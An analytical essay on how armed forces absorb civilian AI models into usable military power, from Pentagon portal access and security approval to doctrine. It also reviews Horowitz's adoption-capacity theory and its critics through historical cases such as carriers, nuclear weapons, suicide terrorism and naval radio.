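# Military adoption capacity and the delay in turning civilian AI into usable military power

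## From a civilian AI model to usable military power

Military adoption capacity is the ability of an armed force to take up a new technology or way of fighting. The idea comes from political science. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that a state needs both the money to buy or build a technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. The second requirement is pressing for artificial intelligence because private companies build the most capable models for civilian customers, and armed forces then have to adapt these general products for their units to fight with.

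A company can release a new AI model to the public in a day, but armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly. The costliest US weapon programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A chatbot is expected to take less time than a weapon program, but even basic office access to one has taken months.

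The Pentagon runs a portal, GenAI.mil, through which about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In January the Department of War (2026), a name the US defense department has also used since late 2025, set a target of giving its users the latest models within 30 days of public release. On February 9 OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its chatbot would join the portal. By June the company expected a launch in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement, following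 what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing.

The 30 days and the 203 days are not directly comparable, because the department counts from a model's release and the longer count starts with a press statement. Gemini was on the portal from the start, so the wait depended on the supplier as well as the technology.

Office access is also far from usable military power, meaning a capability that ordinary units can use repeatedly and effectively in war against an opponent who adapts. Absorption is everything an armed force does to turn an available technology into usable military power, apart from making the physical equipment. Absorption time runs from the day the force can obtain the technology to the day the technology becomes usable military power.

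### Invention, adoption, diffusion and fielding

Invention happens when somebody first makes a new thing work, and adoption happens when a particular armed force puts it to use. *Developing a Model of National Security Innovation* (Greenwalt, 2025) treats invention as one of several inputs to innovation. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, counts something as an innovation only once operators have a working version that they can use, test and, if necessary, take into battle. Most prototypes add to knowledge but never reach that point, so commanders cannot use them.

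Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among many armed forces. Greenwalt writes that new capabilities have usually appeared in one country and then spread to others, at a rate that varies with trade, conflict and alliances. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, instead uses the word for the spread of AI inside a single military, which other writers would call adoption.

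A country that leads in equipment can still lag in adoption. Greenwalt gives the example of France in 1940, which had more tanks than Germany but lost. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Greenwalt quotes, attributed Germany's success to its tactics and to an organization suited to them.

The process continues after fielding, which is the delivery of a system to the units that will use it. The Replicator Initiative, a 2023 US program to supply thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, came with no changes to doctrine (an armed force's official teaching on how it fights) or organization. According to Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, units received the systems without guidance on how to use them. A count of deliveries would still have shown progress. Greenwalt's threshold is also lower than usable military power, because a hand-picked crew with an operational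 prototype can meet it long before ordinary units can repeat the performance against an enemy trying to stop them.

### The stages for a model that helps plan strikes

A headquarters might want a general AI model to help it plan strikes. The model would read intelligence reports, suggest targets, match them to the available aircraft and missiles, and draft orders for officers to check. US forces used similar software in the 2026 war with Iran. A headquarters starting from nothing would go through seven stages, several of which can run at the same time.

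An armed force first needs access to the model, which depends on the supplier's consent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded freedom to use the models for any lawful purpose. The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil, Vincent reported, and early in 2026 the department ordered its personnel to remove Anthropic's products from all national security systems. In August a federal judge found the government's actions illegal, but the removal continued. In September the department was on course to finish a fast-tracked move of its classified work off Anthropic's products by October, about seven months after the order, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. An armed force can therefore lose a model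 it already uses and have to repeat some of the later stages with a substitute.

The next stage is security approval. Strike planning uses secret information, so the model has to run on a classified network. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". ChatGPT was approved in August for Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on networks at Level 6 and at the semi-official Level 7. OpenAI therefore had an agreement for classified networks months before its chatbot opened for unclassified office work, so the stages do not always happen in order.

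An approved model still needs funding and a contract. When the eight agreements became public, some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026). The contract may come before or after the approval. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on several suppliers. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim was to close the gap between the frontier models (the most capable general models at the time) available to the public and those available to the agencies.

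The fourth stage is connection to military data. Without data on the enemy's positions and the force's own stocks, a model can write a fluent plan that does not fit the actual war. In the January strategy, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver catalogs of its data and seven days to justify refusing any of the central AI office's requests for data. The department had required the catalogs since May 2021 and was still enforcing the requirement more than four years later. The state of the data is also a problem. Steckler cites the manager of an Army AI project who in 2024 described the service's data as scattered, unlabeled and in "pretty tough shape".

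Then somebody has to test the model for this task. US law requires field tests of weapons, equipment and munitions under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Testing software costs less than testing aircraft, as Steckler points out, but a good test of strike planning has to reproduce the confusion of war, including an enemy who plants false information. A high score on a civilian benchmark is weak evidence of how the model will perform under those conditions.

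The headquarters itself changes at the doctrine and training stage. Its officers need to know which parts of a plan they may leave to the model, what they must check, and what to do when the model is wrong or the network fails. The Pentagon's standard checklist for such changes covers doctrine, organization, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Steckler describes a US warship captain who, during the 2024 fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The account rests on one interview with a Navy officer. If it is right, the software had passed every earlier stage before the captain's doubts delayed it.

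Hegseth's strategy sets an even higher standard for this stage. It states that an "AI-first" force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows" and that the department should ask how it would have designed its procedures if the technology had existed at the time. A headquarters that only uses AI to draft its old documents faster would not meet that standard.

The last step is permission to act on the output. Commanders have to follow the law of armed conflict and the local rules of engagement, which state when a force may fire. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to the commander's discretion. A planning aid raises fewer difficulties than a weapon that picks its own targets, because an officer still approves each strike, but someone must decide who approves strikes and how closely they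 review each one. That decision is made once and can delay the capability's arrival, while the wait for approval recurs with every strike. In pilots' accounts in Steckler, that wait ranges from five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A model that saves 20 minutes of planning makes less difference when approval takes an hour.

Although the model is software, most of these stages can also call for physical equipment:

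| Stage | Physical equipment it may need |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Little, if the supplier already runs the model on its own machines |
| Security approval | Servers or data centers fit for secret data |
| Money and contract | None |
| Connection to data | Networks, storage and sensors |
| Testing | Computers for simulation; aircraft and ranges for live exercises |
| Doctrine and training | Classified terminals for the staff; units to exercise with |
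| Permission to act | Reliable communications with the approving commander |

Computing is the most demanding requirement. Steckler reports that Ukraine's mix of Western cloud services, domestic data centers and machines near the front is already under strain as the country uses more AI in targeting. A military fighting far from home would need more computing capacity. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but as of August 2026 Congress had not approved the money, and such facilities take years to build. Planning software also does not increase the number of aircraft and missiles available to carry out the plan.

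### The binding delay

With so many stages, "holdup" needs a precise meaning, and project managers have one in the critical path. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, part of a guide to project schedules, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through a sequence of activities. It determines the earliest date the project can finish. Activities off that path have float, which is the amount of time they can slip without delaying the project.

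The binding delay is the one that sets the finishing date, so shortening any other delay leaves that date unchanged. A stage is the binding delay if halving it, with everything else unchanged, would bring the finishing date forward. A stage can be long, expensive and frustrating without being the binding delay.

Take an invented example, with round numbers that describe no real program. After the contract, the hardware (secure servers and terminals, say) takes 30 months to build and install. Meanwhile the force tests the software on borrowed machines for 15 months, and then spends 24 months on doctrine and training, also on borrowed machines. The capability is ready when both tracks are complete:

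finish = max(hardware, testing + doctrine and training) = max(30, 15 + 24) = 39 months

Halving the hardware time to 15 months does not bring the finish forward, because the other track still takes 39. Even at 30 months, hardware has nine months of float. Halving doctrine and training from 24 months to 12 shortens that track to 27 months, but the finish moves forward only nine months, from 39 to 30, because the hardware still takes 30. GAO's *Best Practice 6* advises managers to watch "near-critical" paths because they are likely to overtake the current critical path.

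Now change one assumption. The staff cannot train on borrowed machines and must wait for the real ones, while testing goes on as before:

finish = max(hardware, testing) + doctrine and training = max(30, 15) + 24 = 54 months

Each month saved on hardware now brings the date forward by a month, at least until the hardware time falls to the 15 months that testing needs. Each month saved on doctrine and training also brings the date forward by a month. Shortening testing no longer affects the date.

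| Finish, in months after the contract | Training beside the hardware | Training after the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 39 | 54 |
| Halve the hardware time | 39 | 39 |
| Halve doctrine and training | 30 | 42 |
| Halve testing | 31.5 | 54 |

Both columns use the same durations. Two analysts could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether hardware or organization determines when the capability becomes usable, if they differ on whether people can train before the equipment arrives. In the right-hand column, no single delay determines the timing.

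In real cases, some of the learning can happen during delivery and some only after it, as with Ukraine's F-16s. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send the fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon after, but the first jets arrived only in August 2024. According to Steckler, Ukraine needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Delivering the jets earlier would have helped only to the extent that pilots were ready to switch to them.

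The answer also depends on the use. One job for the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is filling out travel forms, according to Vincent. That job requires little doctrine, and the tool is close to full usefulness once security testing is finished. Using the same model in a strike-planning headquarters also requires suitable data, trained staff and rules of engagement. An autonomous drone needs a factory and suppliers as well. When a model is updated, the new version may need fresh security checks and tests, but the contract, the data connections and much of the staff's training carry over.

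The durations are not fixed either. Steckler expects a total war with a major power to remove many political and bureaucratic delays, but not component shortages or the difficulty of integrating new systems at scale. The delay that sets the date in peacetime could then shrink until something else sets it, as hardware does at 30 months in the example.

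## Adoption capacity: what an armed force must have to take up an innovation

Armed forces that want to use the same technology go through much the same stages, but some complete them quickly and others never do. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is an attempt to explain why. Having an invention early is not enough to gain an advantage from it. Between 1850 and 1880, the French navy was the first to develop shell guns and to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. According to *Power and Arms* (Larsen 2018), a master's thesis that sets out Horowitz's theory in detail, France gained no real advantage over Britain, because disagreements inside the navy kept it from working the new ships into its strategy.

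Horowitz's theory covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight that help them turn their resources into power. A fleet that wins battles with carrier aircraft is such an innovation, while the aircraft carrier by itself is only a technology. Each innovation has a "demonstration point", when a first user shows the world roughly what it can do. *Book Review*, a critical assessment of the theory in the student journal YRIS, identifies the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 as that point for nuclear weapons. Other states then have to respond. Horowitz argues that once they know enough about the innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much money and organizational change it requires.

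### Money and organizational capital

Financial intensity is the amount of resources an actor must mobilize to adopt an innovation. It rises with the cost of each unit of hardware. It is lower when the underlying technology is commercial, because civilian companies then develop and spread it for profit, whereas a purely military technology such as stealth depends on defense budgets. Larsen points out that a force can also afford to experiment with cheap units. A B-2 bomber, at one to two billion dollars, is too expensive to experiment with freely.

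Organizational capital is an organization's ability to change its tasks, training and structure to use an innovation. One way to estimate it for a company is to subtract the value of its physical assets from its stock-market value. Armed forces have no share price, so Horowitz uses three indicators, which he describes in the book and in an article from the same year, *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*.

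An armed force's capacity to adopt an innovation depends partly on how narrowly it defines its critical task, meaning what it thinks it is there to do. An organization that confuses its goal with its usual method finds the method hard to change. Horowitz gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, which was so attached to overwhelming firepower that it measured success by counting enemy dead and was slower to take up counterinsurgency. The US Marines define their objectives more broadly and so should adapt more easily. Horowitz uses internal documents to judge how narrowly an organization defines its task.

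Another indicator is how much the organization spends on experimentation, which Larsen takes from budgets. He distinguishes this from general research spending because a force can devote a large research budget to improving its last successful weapon.

The remaining indicator of organizational capital is age, with older militaries rated lower. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Horowitz expects organizations to accumulate layers of decision-making, vetoes and people whose standing depends on existing methods as they get older. He restarts the count of a national military's age when the regime changes or the country loses a major war.

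An actor adopts an innovation successfully only if it meets both demands:

money available ≥ money required

organizational capital available ≥ organizational capital required

Surplus money does not make up for an organizational shortfall. During the Cold War the Soviet navy had ample funds and experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but Horowitz notes that it never seriously challenged the US Navy. The two conditions are also thresholds, so they can suggest which forces will adopt an innovation and in roughly what order, but not how long each will take.

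### Four combinations and their likely winners

Horowitz expects an innovation to spread more slowly, and fewer states to attempt it, as either demand rises. The demands differ in whom they favor. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, because rich states can afford them, and cheap ones threaten it. Innovations that require a lot of reorganization give the first successful user a longer lead. They are also the ones on which, in Horowitz's account, wealthy powers often stumble, to the benefit of smaller and more nimble actors. Putting these rules together gives four combinations:

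| Money required | Organizational change required | Predicted spread | Likely winners | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest, with few adopters | A rich first mover that can also reorganize, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Slow, limited by wealth | Existing great powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Uneven: quick among flexible organizations, slow among established ones | Smaller and younger actors | Suicide terrorism |
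| Low | Low | Fastest | Nobody for long, as rivals soon catch up | None |

Battlefleet warfare, the remaining case, is in the middle of both scales. The rules do not determine whether an expensive but simple innovation spreads faster than a cheap but disruptive one.

A state that cannot adopt an innovation can counter it with something cheaper, ally with a state that has it, or become neutral and withdraw from the competition. Countering also suits a state that hopes to adopt the innovation later and needs protection in the meantime. Allying means giving up some freedom of action. Terrorist groups have fewer options because they cannot declare neutrality in a war they are fighting, and most are too small to protect one another, although they can share knowledge.

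Larsen, following Horowitz, thinks the states most likely to choose a bad response to an innovation are major powers that lack the organization to adopt it. Such a power has often invested heavily in the previous way of fighting and succeeded with it, which makes change harder. It may still try to adopt the new way of fighting to keep its rank.

Besides capacity, a state's motives affect whether it adopts an innovation. In the Napoleonic wars, Archduke Charles of Austria failed to introduce French-style reforms in full, partly because mobilizing the population would have endangered the regime. A state may also face no threat that makes an innovation worth having. Horowitz accepts that such motives matter, but his theory covers only supply, meaning what states are able to adopt, and this limit becomes important when the theory is applied to its cases.

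### Carriers, battleships and nuclear weapons

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 with HMS *Furious*. The Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, and it saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had invested less in battleships and had to cover the whole Pacific, and they came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield. The United States reorganized its fleet accordingly during the Second World War. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China had worked on it for two decades when Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) described its navy as only starting to become competent. Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

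This slow spread fits the prediction for an innovation that is demanding on both scales, but only if success is defined strictly. YRIS objects that Horowitz's book seems to count only an American-style group, with a supercarrier and its escorts, as adoption. France's *Charles de Gaulle* is a failure by that standard, even though it launches its aircraft by catapult. A graded measure would show several partial adopters instead of a single complete one.

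In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship armed almost entirely with big guns. Germany launched its first equivalent two years later. Gunnery officers had to learn advanced mathematics and crews had to master engines, but both still expected to win by gun battles between large ships. Horowitz finds that dreadnoughts spread as the theory predicts. They also helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. That advantage came from the ships Britain already owned, and neither the price of a dreadnought nor a navy's organizational capital measures it.

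Submarines and torpedo boats required more of the same navy in the same years. Admiral John Fisher wanted to defend Britain with flotillas of them, which would have displaced the big-gun battles on which the Royal Navy had built its dominance. Larsen cites the scale of that upheaval as one reason Fisher failed. Since the country and period were the same, national wealth cannot explain why one innovation succeeded and the other did not.

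Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganization, since even a few crude bombs give a state enormous power. The United States tested one in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. All were major powers, as adoption capacity theory predicts. Many other states that could have built the bomb instead relied on American protection and accepted the obligations of an alliance.

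North Korea is the obvious anomaly because it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 with one of the world's poorest economies. Horowitz argues that the cost of adoption falls over time, as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, and that a state can invest gradually in a nuclear program, which it cannot do with a carrier. YRIS favors a different explanation, that a state that wants the bomb badly enough will get it. South Korea, which is far richer, had a program but dropped it once the United States extended its nuclear umbrella and it no longer needed its own weapon. The Korean cases support YRIS on the main point, since each country's choice depended on how much it wanted the bomb rather than on its wealth. Governments also decide how much of their economy to spend on defense, typically between 1 and 10 percent, so the money available for a weapon depends partly on how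 much the state wants it.

### Suicide terrorism and the dispute over age

Of Horowitz's cases, suicide terrorism has by far the most actors and is the only one in which he tests organizational capital statistically. An attack is cheap, and the bomb is often said to cost $150. Most of the difficulty is organizational, because a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and accept the loss of members. Horowitz therefore expects established groups to have trouble adopting the tactic even though all of them can afford it.

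Hezbollah formed in Lebanon in 1982 and carried out its first suicide attack that November. It became internationally known for the method after the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque country never adopted suicide bombing. The Palestinian group Fatah adopted it only during the second intifada, years after its younger rival Hamas. Hamas probably learned the method directly from Hezbollah, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992.

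Horowitz analyzed 233 groups that had each carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. A group's age was 2006 minus the year in which it formed, so Hamas, from 1988, scored 18 and the Provisional IRA, from 1969, scored 37. His simplest model estimates the odds of adoption from age alone:

ln(odds of adoption) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age

This gives a probability of about 17 percent for a group with Hamas's score and about 5 percent for one with the Provisional IRA's. Each additional ten years of age roughly halves the odds. The effect of age was smaller but still statistically significant when Horowitz controlled for the groups' motives, locations and links to al-Qaeda.

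Religion mattered a great deal. For religiously motivated groups aged five years or less, the estimated probability was between 50 and 60 percent. It dropped to 27 percent at age 15 and 15 percent at age 22. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5 percent, even at the youngest ages, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz suggests that religious networks passed on the necessary know-how, which secular groups found harder to get. That is plausible, but a general theory of organizational rigidity should also apply to secular groups, and age had no clear effect on them here.

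The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute even the effect among religious groups. They reanalyzed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

Gilli and Gilli first object to Horowitz's use of an organization's age to measure its flexibility. Horowitz took the language of "disruptive" innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, whose work is about the difficulties of large firms. Christensen describes young firms that failed to cope with disruptive innovations and old ones that succeeded, so Gilli and Gilli consider size a better measure.

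They also object to how Horowitz calculates age. A group that formed in 1983 and dissolved a year later scores 23, although it never had time to grow a bureaucracy. The score measures how recently a group formed, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those groups may have adopted suicide bombing because they appeared when it was prominent and wanted to use it from the start. The same problem weakens the figure of 50 to 60 percent, because the groups that score five or less are those that formed from 2001 on, whatever their age when they took up the tactic.

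Horowitz replies, as quoted by Gilli and Gilli, that adoption capacity theory does not apply Christensen's theory directly. It draws on a wider literature, in particular Rebecca Henderson's study of firms that made photolithography equipment, and he calls size "inappropriate for testing adoption capacity theory". He argues that the test should compare a group's starting date with the debut of the innovation, and that groups from before 1981 should be less likely to adopt it than later ones. He also ran new models, including one that accounted for each group's last active year, and he left out groups that had disappeared before 1987, when the tactic was still new.

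Gilli and Gilli respond that Henderson, too, writes of "large established firms", and that Horowitz suggests in a footnote to his own article that size might reduce the adoption of disruptive innovations, though the data to test this were lacking. They collected the data, dividing groups into four classes from under 100 members to over 10,000, and found that size had either no effect or a positive one, contrary to what the theory implies. Horowitz finds the classes too coarse, since a group of 100 and a group of 1,000 can fall into the same one, and suggests that a group may need to be big enough to adopt and small enough to innovate. According to Gilli and Gilli, his own results were much like theirs.

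Researchers also disagree about terrorist groups' motives for adopting suicide attacks. Horowitz assumed that all groups had an interest in the tactic, so those that did not adopt it appear to have been unable to. Gilli and Gilli argue that groups turn to suicide attacks when they face armies too strong for ordinary methods. They measured this by the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. When they included that measure, organizational age was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of nine models. Horowitz objects that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets, where armored vehicles are irrelevant, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001. Both objections have some merit. Braun and Genkin offer a third explanation in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (2014), arguing that a collectivist culture makes the tactic more acceptable.

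The case therefore gives the theory little support. It does not refute the broader idea that organization matters. In separate work, Gilli and Gilli found that organizational challenges do hold back the spread of drone warfare.

### Measuring organizational capital before the outcome

Critics also suspect that the theory is circular. If the only evidence that a military had enough organizational capital is that it adopted the innovation, the theory explains nothing. To avoid this, Horowitz called for measuring organizational capital just before an innovation appears. His three indicators are meant to make that possible, since a researcher can read a force's planning documents, add up its spending on experiments and date its last defeat without knowing what it will adopt next.

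The indicators leave a lot of room for judgment. The age of the US military in 2026, for example, depends on which war counts as its last lost major war. It is about half a century old if that war is Vietnam and five years old if it is Afghanistan. If neither counts, the US military is one of the oldest in the world. YRIS raises the more basic concern that an old organization may have survived because it adapts well. Horowitz also gives no rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict, as they would for a force that spends heavily on experiments but defines its task narrowly.

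Horowitz could find little systematic evidence on how terrorist groups experiment or define their tasks, so his statistical analysis relies on the groups' age. To explain why the Tamil Tigers, a secular group in Sri Lanka, became the most frequent users of suicide attacks, he suggests that they may have had an unusually broad view of their task. He had no measurement of this, and without one, such an explanation is easy to supply after the fact.

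The amount of organizational capital an innovation requires is even harder to estimate. Horowitz estimates it from the characteristics of the first actor to use the innovation, so the method cannot be applied until there is a first actor. Larsen concedes that this method is flawed and adds that the requirement can fall over time. The requirement can also differ between adopters, as when carrier warfare required more organizational capital from a navy devoted to battleships than from one that was not.

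Analysts can thus partly measure organizational capital in advance, well enough to say that one force looks more rigid than another. A convincing test would score several armed forces, and set the weight of each indicator, before anyone knew which would succeed. Researchers could run this test on military AI because its most disruptive uses are still developing, but not on historical cases, whose outcomes are already known.

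### Where the uses of AI fall

In his 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine as a general-purpose technology. He did not consider it a military innovation in itself, and he thought no armed force had yet used it in a way that amounted to one. Anyone applying the theory therefore has to assess particular uses of AI.

On the financial side, he separated making a model from using it. Training an advanced model takes expensive computing hardware, but the finished model is software, which can run on far less hardware and is easier to copy. Commercial demand speeds up the spread further. He expected any lead in commercially useful applications to be short, much as nobody could keep a lasting advantage in railways once companies everywhere were building them to carry goods. Countries with equal access to a technology could still differ in how they used it. In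 the mid-nineteenth century every European country could have railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

*AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, an essay Horowitz wrote during the coronavirus pandemic, distinguishes between general and specialized military uses of AI. General uses adapt commercial software and should spread fast. Specialized uses, such as software that helps a commander manage a complex battle, have few civilian equivalents, so armed forces would have to pay for the research themselves and could keep the results secret. The essay concerns systems built for a single task. The general-purpose models of 2026 blur the distinction because the same product can serve an office and a strike-planning headquarters.

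An AI office assistant is low on both scales because the supplier has already paid to develop it and a clerk who uses it to draft letters still has the same job. Horowitz expected most military uses of AI to be in areas like logistics and personnel, far from the fighting. The theory predicts that armed forces will adopt such tools quickly but gain little advantage over rivals, who can buy similar ones. But neither scale includes security testing, which delayed even ChatGPT's arrival on the Pentagon's portal.

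Targeting aids fall into more than one cell. Project Maven, a US program that began by using commercial image-recognition methods to analyze drone video, was in Horowitz's view relatively easy to adopt. It did not threaten any high-status group or change how the services operate. The financial demand is moderate because a military version needs secure networks and protection against hacking and deception. If the software also proposes targets, assigns weapons and coordinates a whole operation, the organizational demand rises steeply. The force then needs new specialties and must promote officers who understand both operations and algorithms.

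An autonomous drone force is harder to place because the parts of the financial scale give conflicting results. Each drone may be cheap and full of commercial components, but buying enough of them for a long war can cost a great deal. Military swarms also have to keep working while an enemy shoots down some of their drones, a requirement commercial swarms don't face. The organizational demand depends on who is adopting. An air force built around a few expensive aircraft and their pilots would have to change its structure and its path to high command, while a force without such aircraft has less to give up.

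| Use of AI | Money required | Organizational change required | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Low | Low | Fast spread, little lasting advantage |
| Targeting aid for existing analysts | Low to moderate | Low | Fairly fast spread among forces with good data and networks |
| Software that coordinates a whole battle | High | High | Slow spread, long lead for a successful first mover |
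| Autonomous drone force | Low per drone, high in total | High for a pilot-centered air force, lower for a newcomer | Uneven spread, with an opening for smaller forces |

These placements are approximate and can change. Cheaper computing would make the third use less expensive, and the first mover's lead would be shorter if others copied its algorithm.

If the theory is right, the United States should take up the first two uses without much trouble and struggle with the others, as Britain did with the carrier. Horowitz saw an early sign of such trouble in the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Instead of developing it into a stealthy armed aircraft, the US Navy bought the MQ-25, an unmanned tanker that refuels piloted fighters. Horowitz attributes the decision to bureaucratic resistance, which is consistent with the Navy choosing a tanker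 that supports pilots over an armed drone that might have replaced them. But the Navy could also have chosen the tanker because it wanted its existing fighters to fly farther.

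## AI as a general-purpose technology and the precedent of electricity

Horowitz's theory requires assessing each military use of AI separately. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) consider all the uses together, as parts of one long change like the spread of electricity through armed forces. They expect the largest effects to take decades and to favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian base of skills and industry.

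Ding and Dafoe start from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which has three characteristics. It keeps improving for a long time. It is pervasive, meaning that many kinds of users apply it to many purposes. Screws are not pervasive in this sense, because almost every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. It also has strong complementarities, so most of its benefits depend on changes in the technologies around it. Electricity, the steam engine and the computer have all three. Aircraft engines have improved enormously, but Ding and Dafoe exclude them because they have too few uses.

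### Why the gains come late

The need for complementary changes explains much of the delay. In a typical nineteenth-century American factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the drawbacks: the shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, the machines had to stand in rows beside them, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

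Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and at first they only replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but it still distributed that power inside the building in the same way. Steam was often still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power.

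Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor, which made the overhead shafts unnecessary. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, an essay on the economist Paul David's research, explains that factories could then move into light, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

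Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power capacity in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, according to Ding and Dafoe's 2021 draft of *Engines of Power*. Yet by Devine's figures, output per hour of work grew by only 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital fell for 40 years and then began to rise. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to a new type of factory designed around electric power. Ristuccia and Solomou question this link in a comparison of five industrial countries, cited by Ding and Dafoe.

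### Broad, indirect and delayed military effects

Ding and Dafoe apply this pattern to armed forces by treating branches and units like the industries of an economy. They call the result a general-purpose military transformation.

The effects of a general-purpose technology are broad and therefore hard to foresee. Late nineteenth-century writers expected electricity to produce death rays and other war-winning weapons. Armed forces mostly used it for searchlights, firing guns, telephones and radio. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity also contributed to innovations that historians usually list under other names. The dreadnought, for example, could hit distant targets because electrical range finders and communications let one central position direct all its heavy guns.

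A general-purpose technology affects military power partly through the factories that make weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building them at a rate of 30,000 a year. Electric motors were one of many causes of that increase. If AI raises industrial productivity similarly, it could shorten hardware delays as well as give units new tools.

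The third feature is delay. Ding and Dafoe's draft gives these dates for two uses of electricity:

| Use | First introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
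| Electrically powered army guns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s (United States) |

The rows for late adopters exaggerate the delay. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, 50 years before Germany had fully equipped its air force with radio, but there were no airplanes for the first 15 of those years. The army gun is a fast-firing machine gun of the 1950s, a new weapon rather than a late copy of a naval one. The naval rows are better evidence, showing about 14 years between introduction and wide adoption for radio and about 40 for electric firing.

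### Naval radio and the shortage of electricians

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Ding and Dafoe attribute the delay to senior officers who saw radio as a threat to their authority. Captains had been free to run their ships as they chose once out of sight of land, but radio let Washington give them orders at sea. Howeth (1963), in *Early Usage of Naval Radio*, quotes the Navy's first civilian radio expert, George Clark, who recalled that captains often ordered the set shut down and calls from shore ignored.

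Some of the distrust of the equipment was justified. In a 1906 exercise, the USS *Maryland* sent one message to another ship 12 times without getting an acknowledgment. Howeth's *Early Growth of Naval Communications* (1963) explains that nobody could legally build a set with all the best components because companies refused to license their patents to one another. In 1907 the Navy ordered 26 radiotelephones and allowed 40 days to make them. The radiotelephones failed, which strengthened the belief that radio would never be reliable within a fleet.

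The last part of the delay was more clearly organizational. In 1912 the Atlantic Fleet got its first radio officer, Lieutenant Hooper, who trained young officers and imposed discipline on the operators. The fleet's commander still refused to maneuver his ships by radio. His successor, Charles Badger, took over in 1913 and directed the battleships by radio alone for a whole day. Within a week, a squall hid 16 battleships from one another as they were getting under way, and Badger used radio to lead them through a narrow channel. Howeth's *United States Naval Radio Prior to World War I* (1963) attributes the improvement mainly to training, discipline and a more willing commander.

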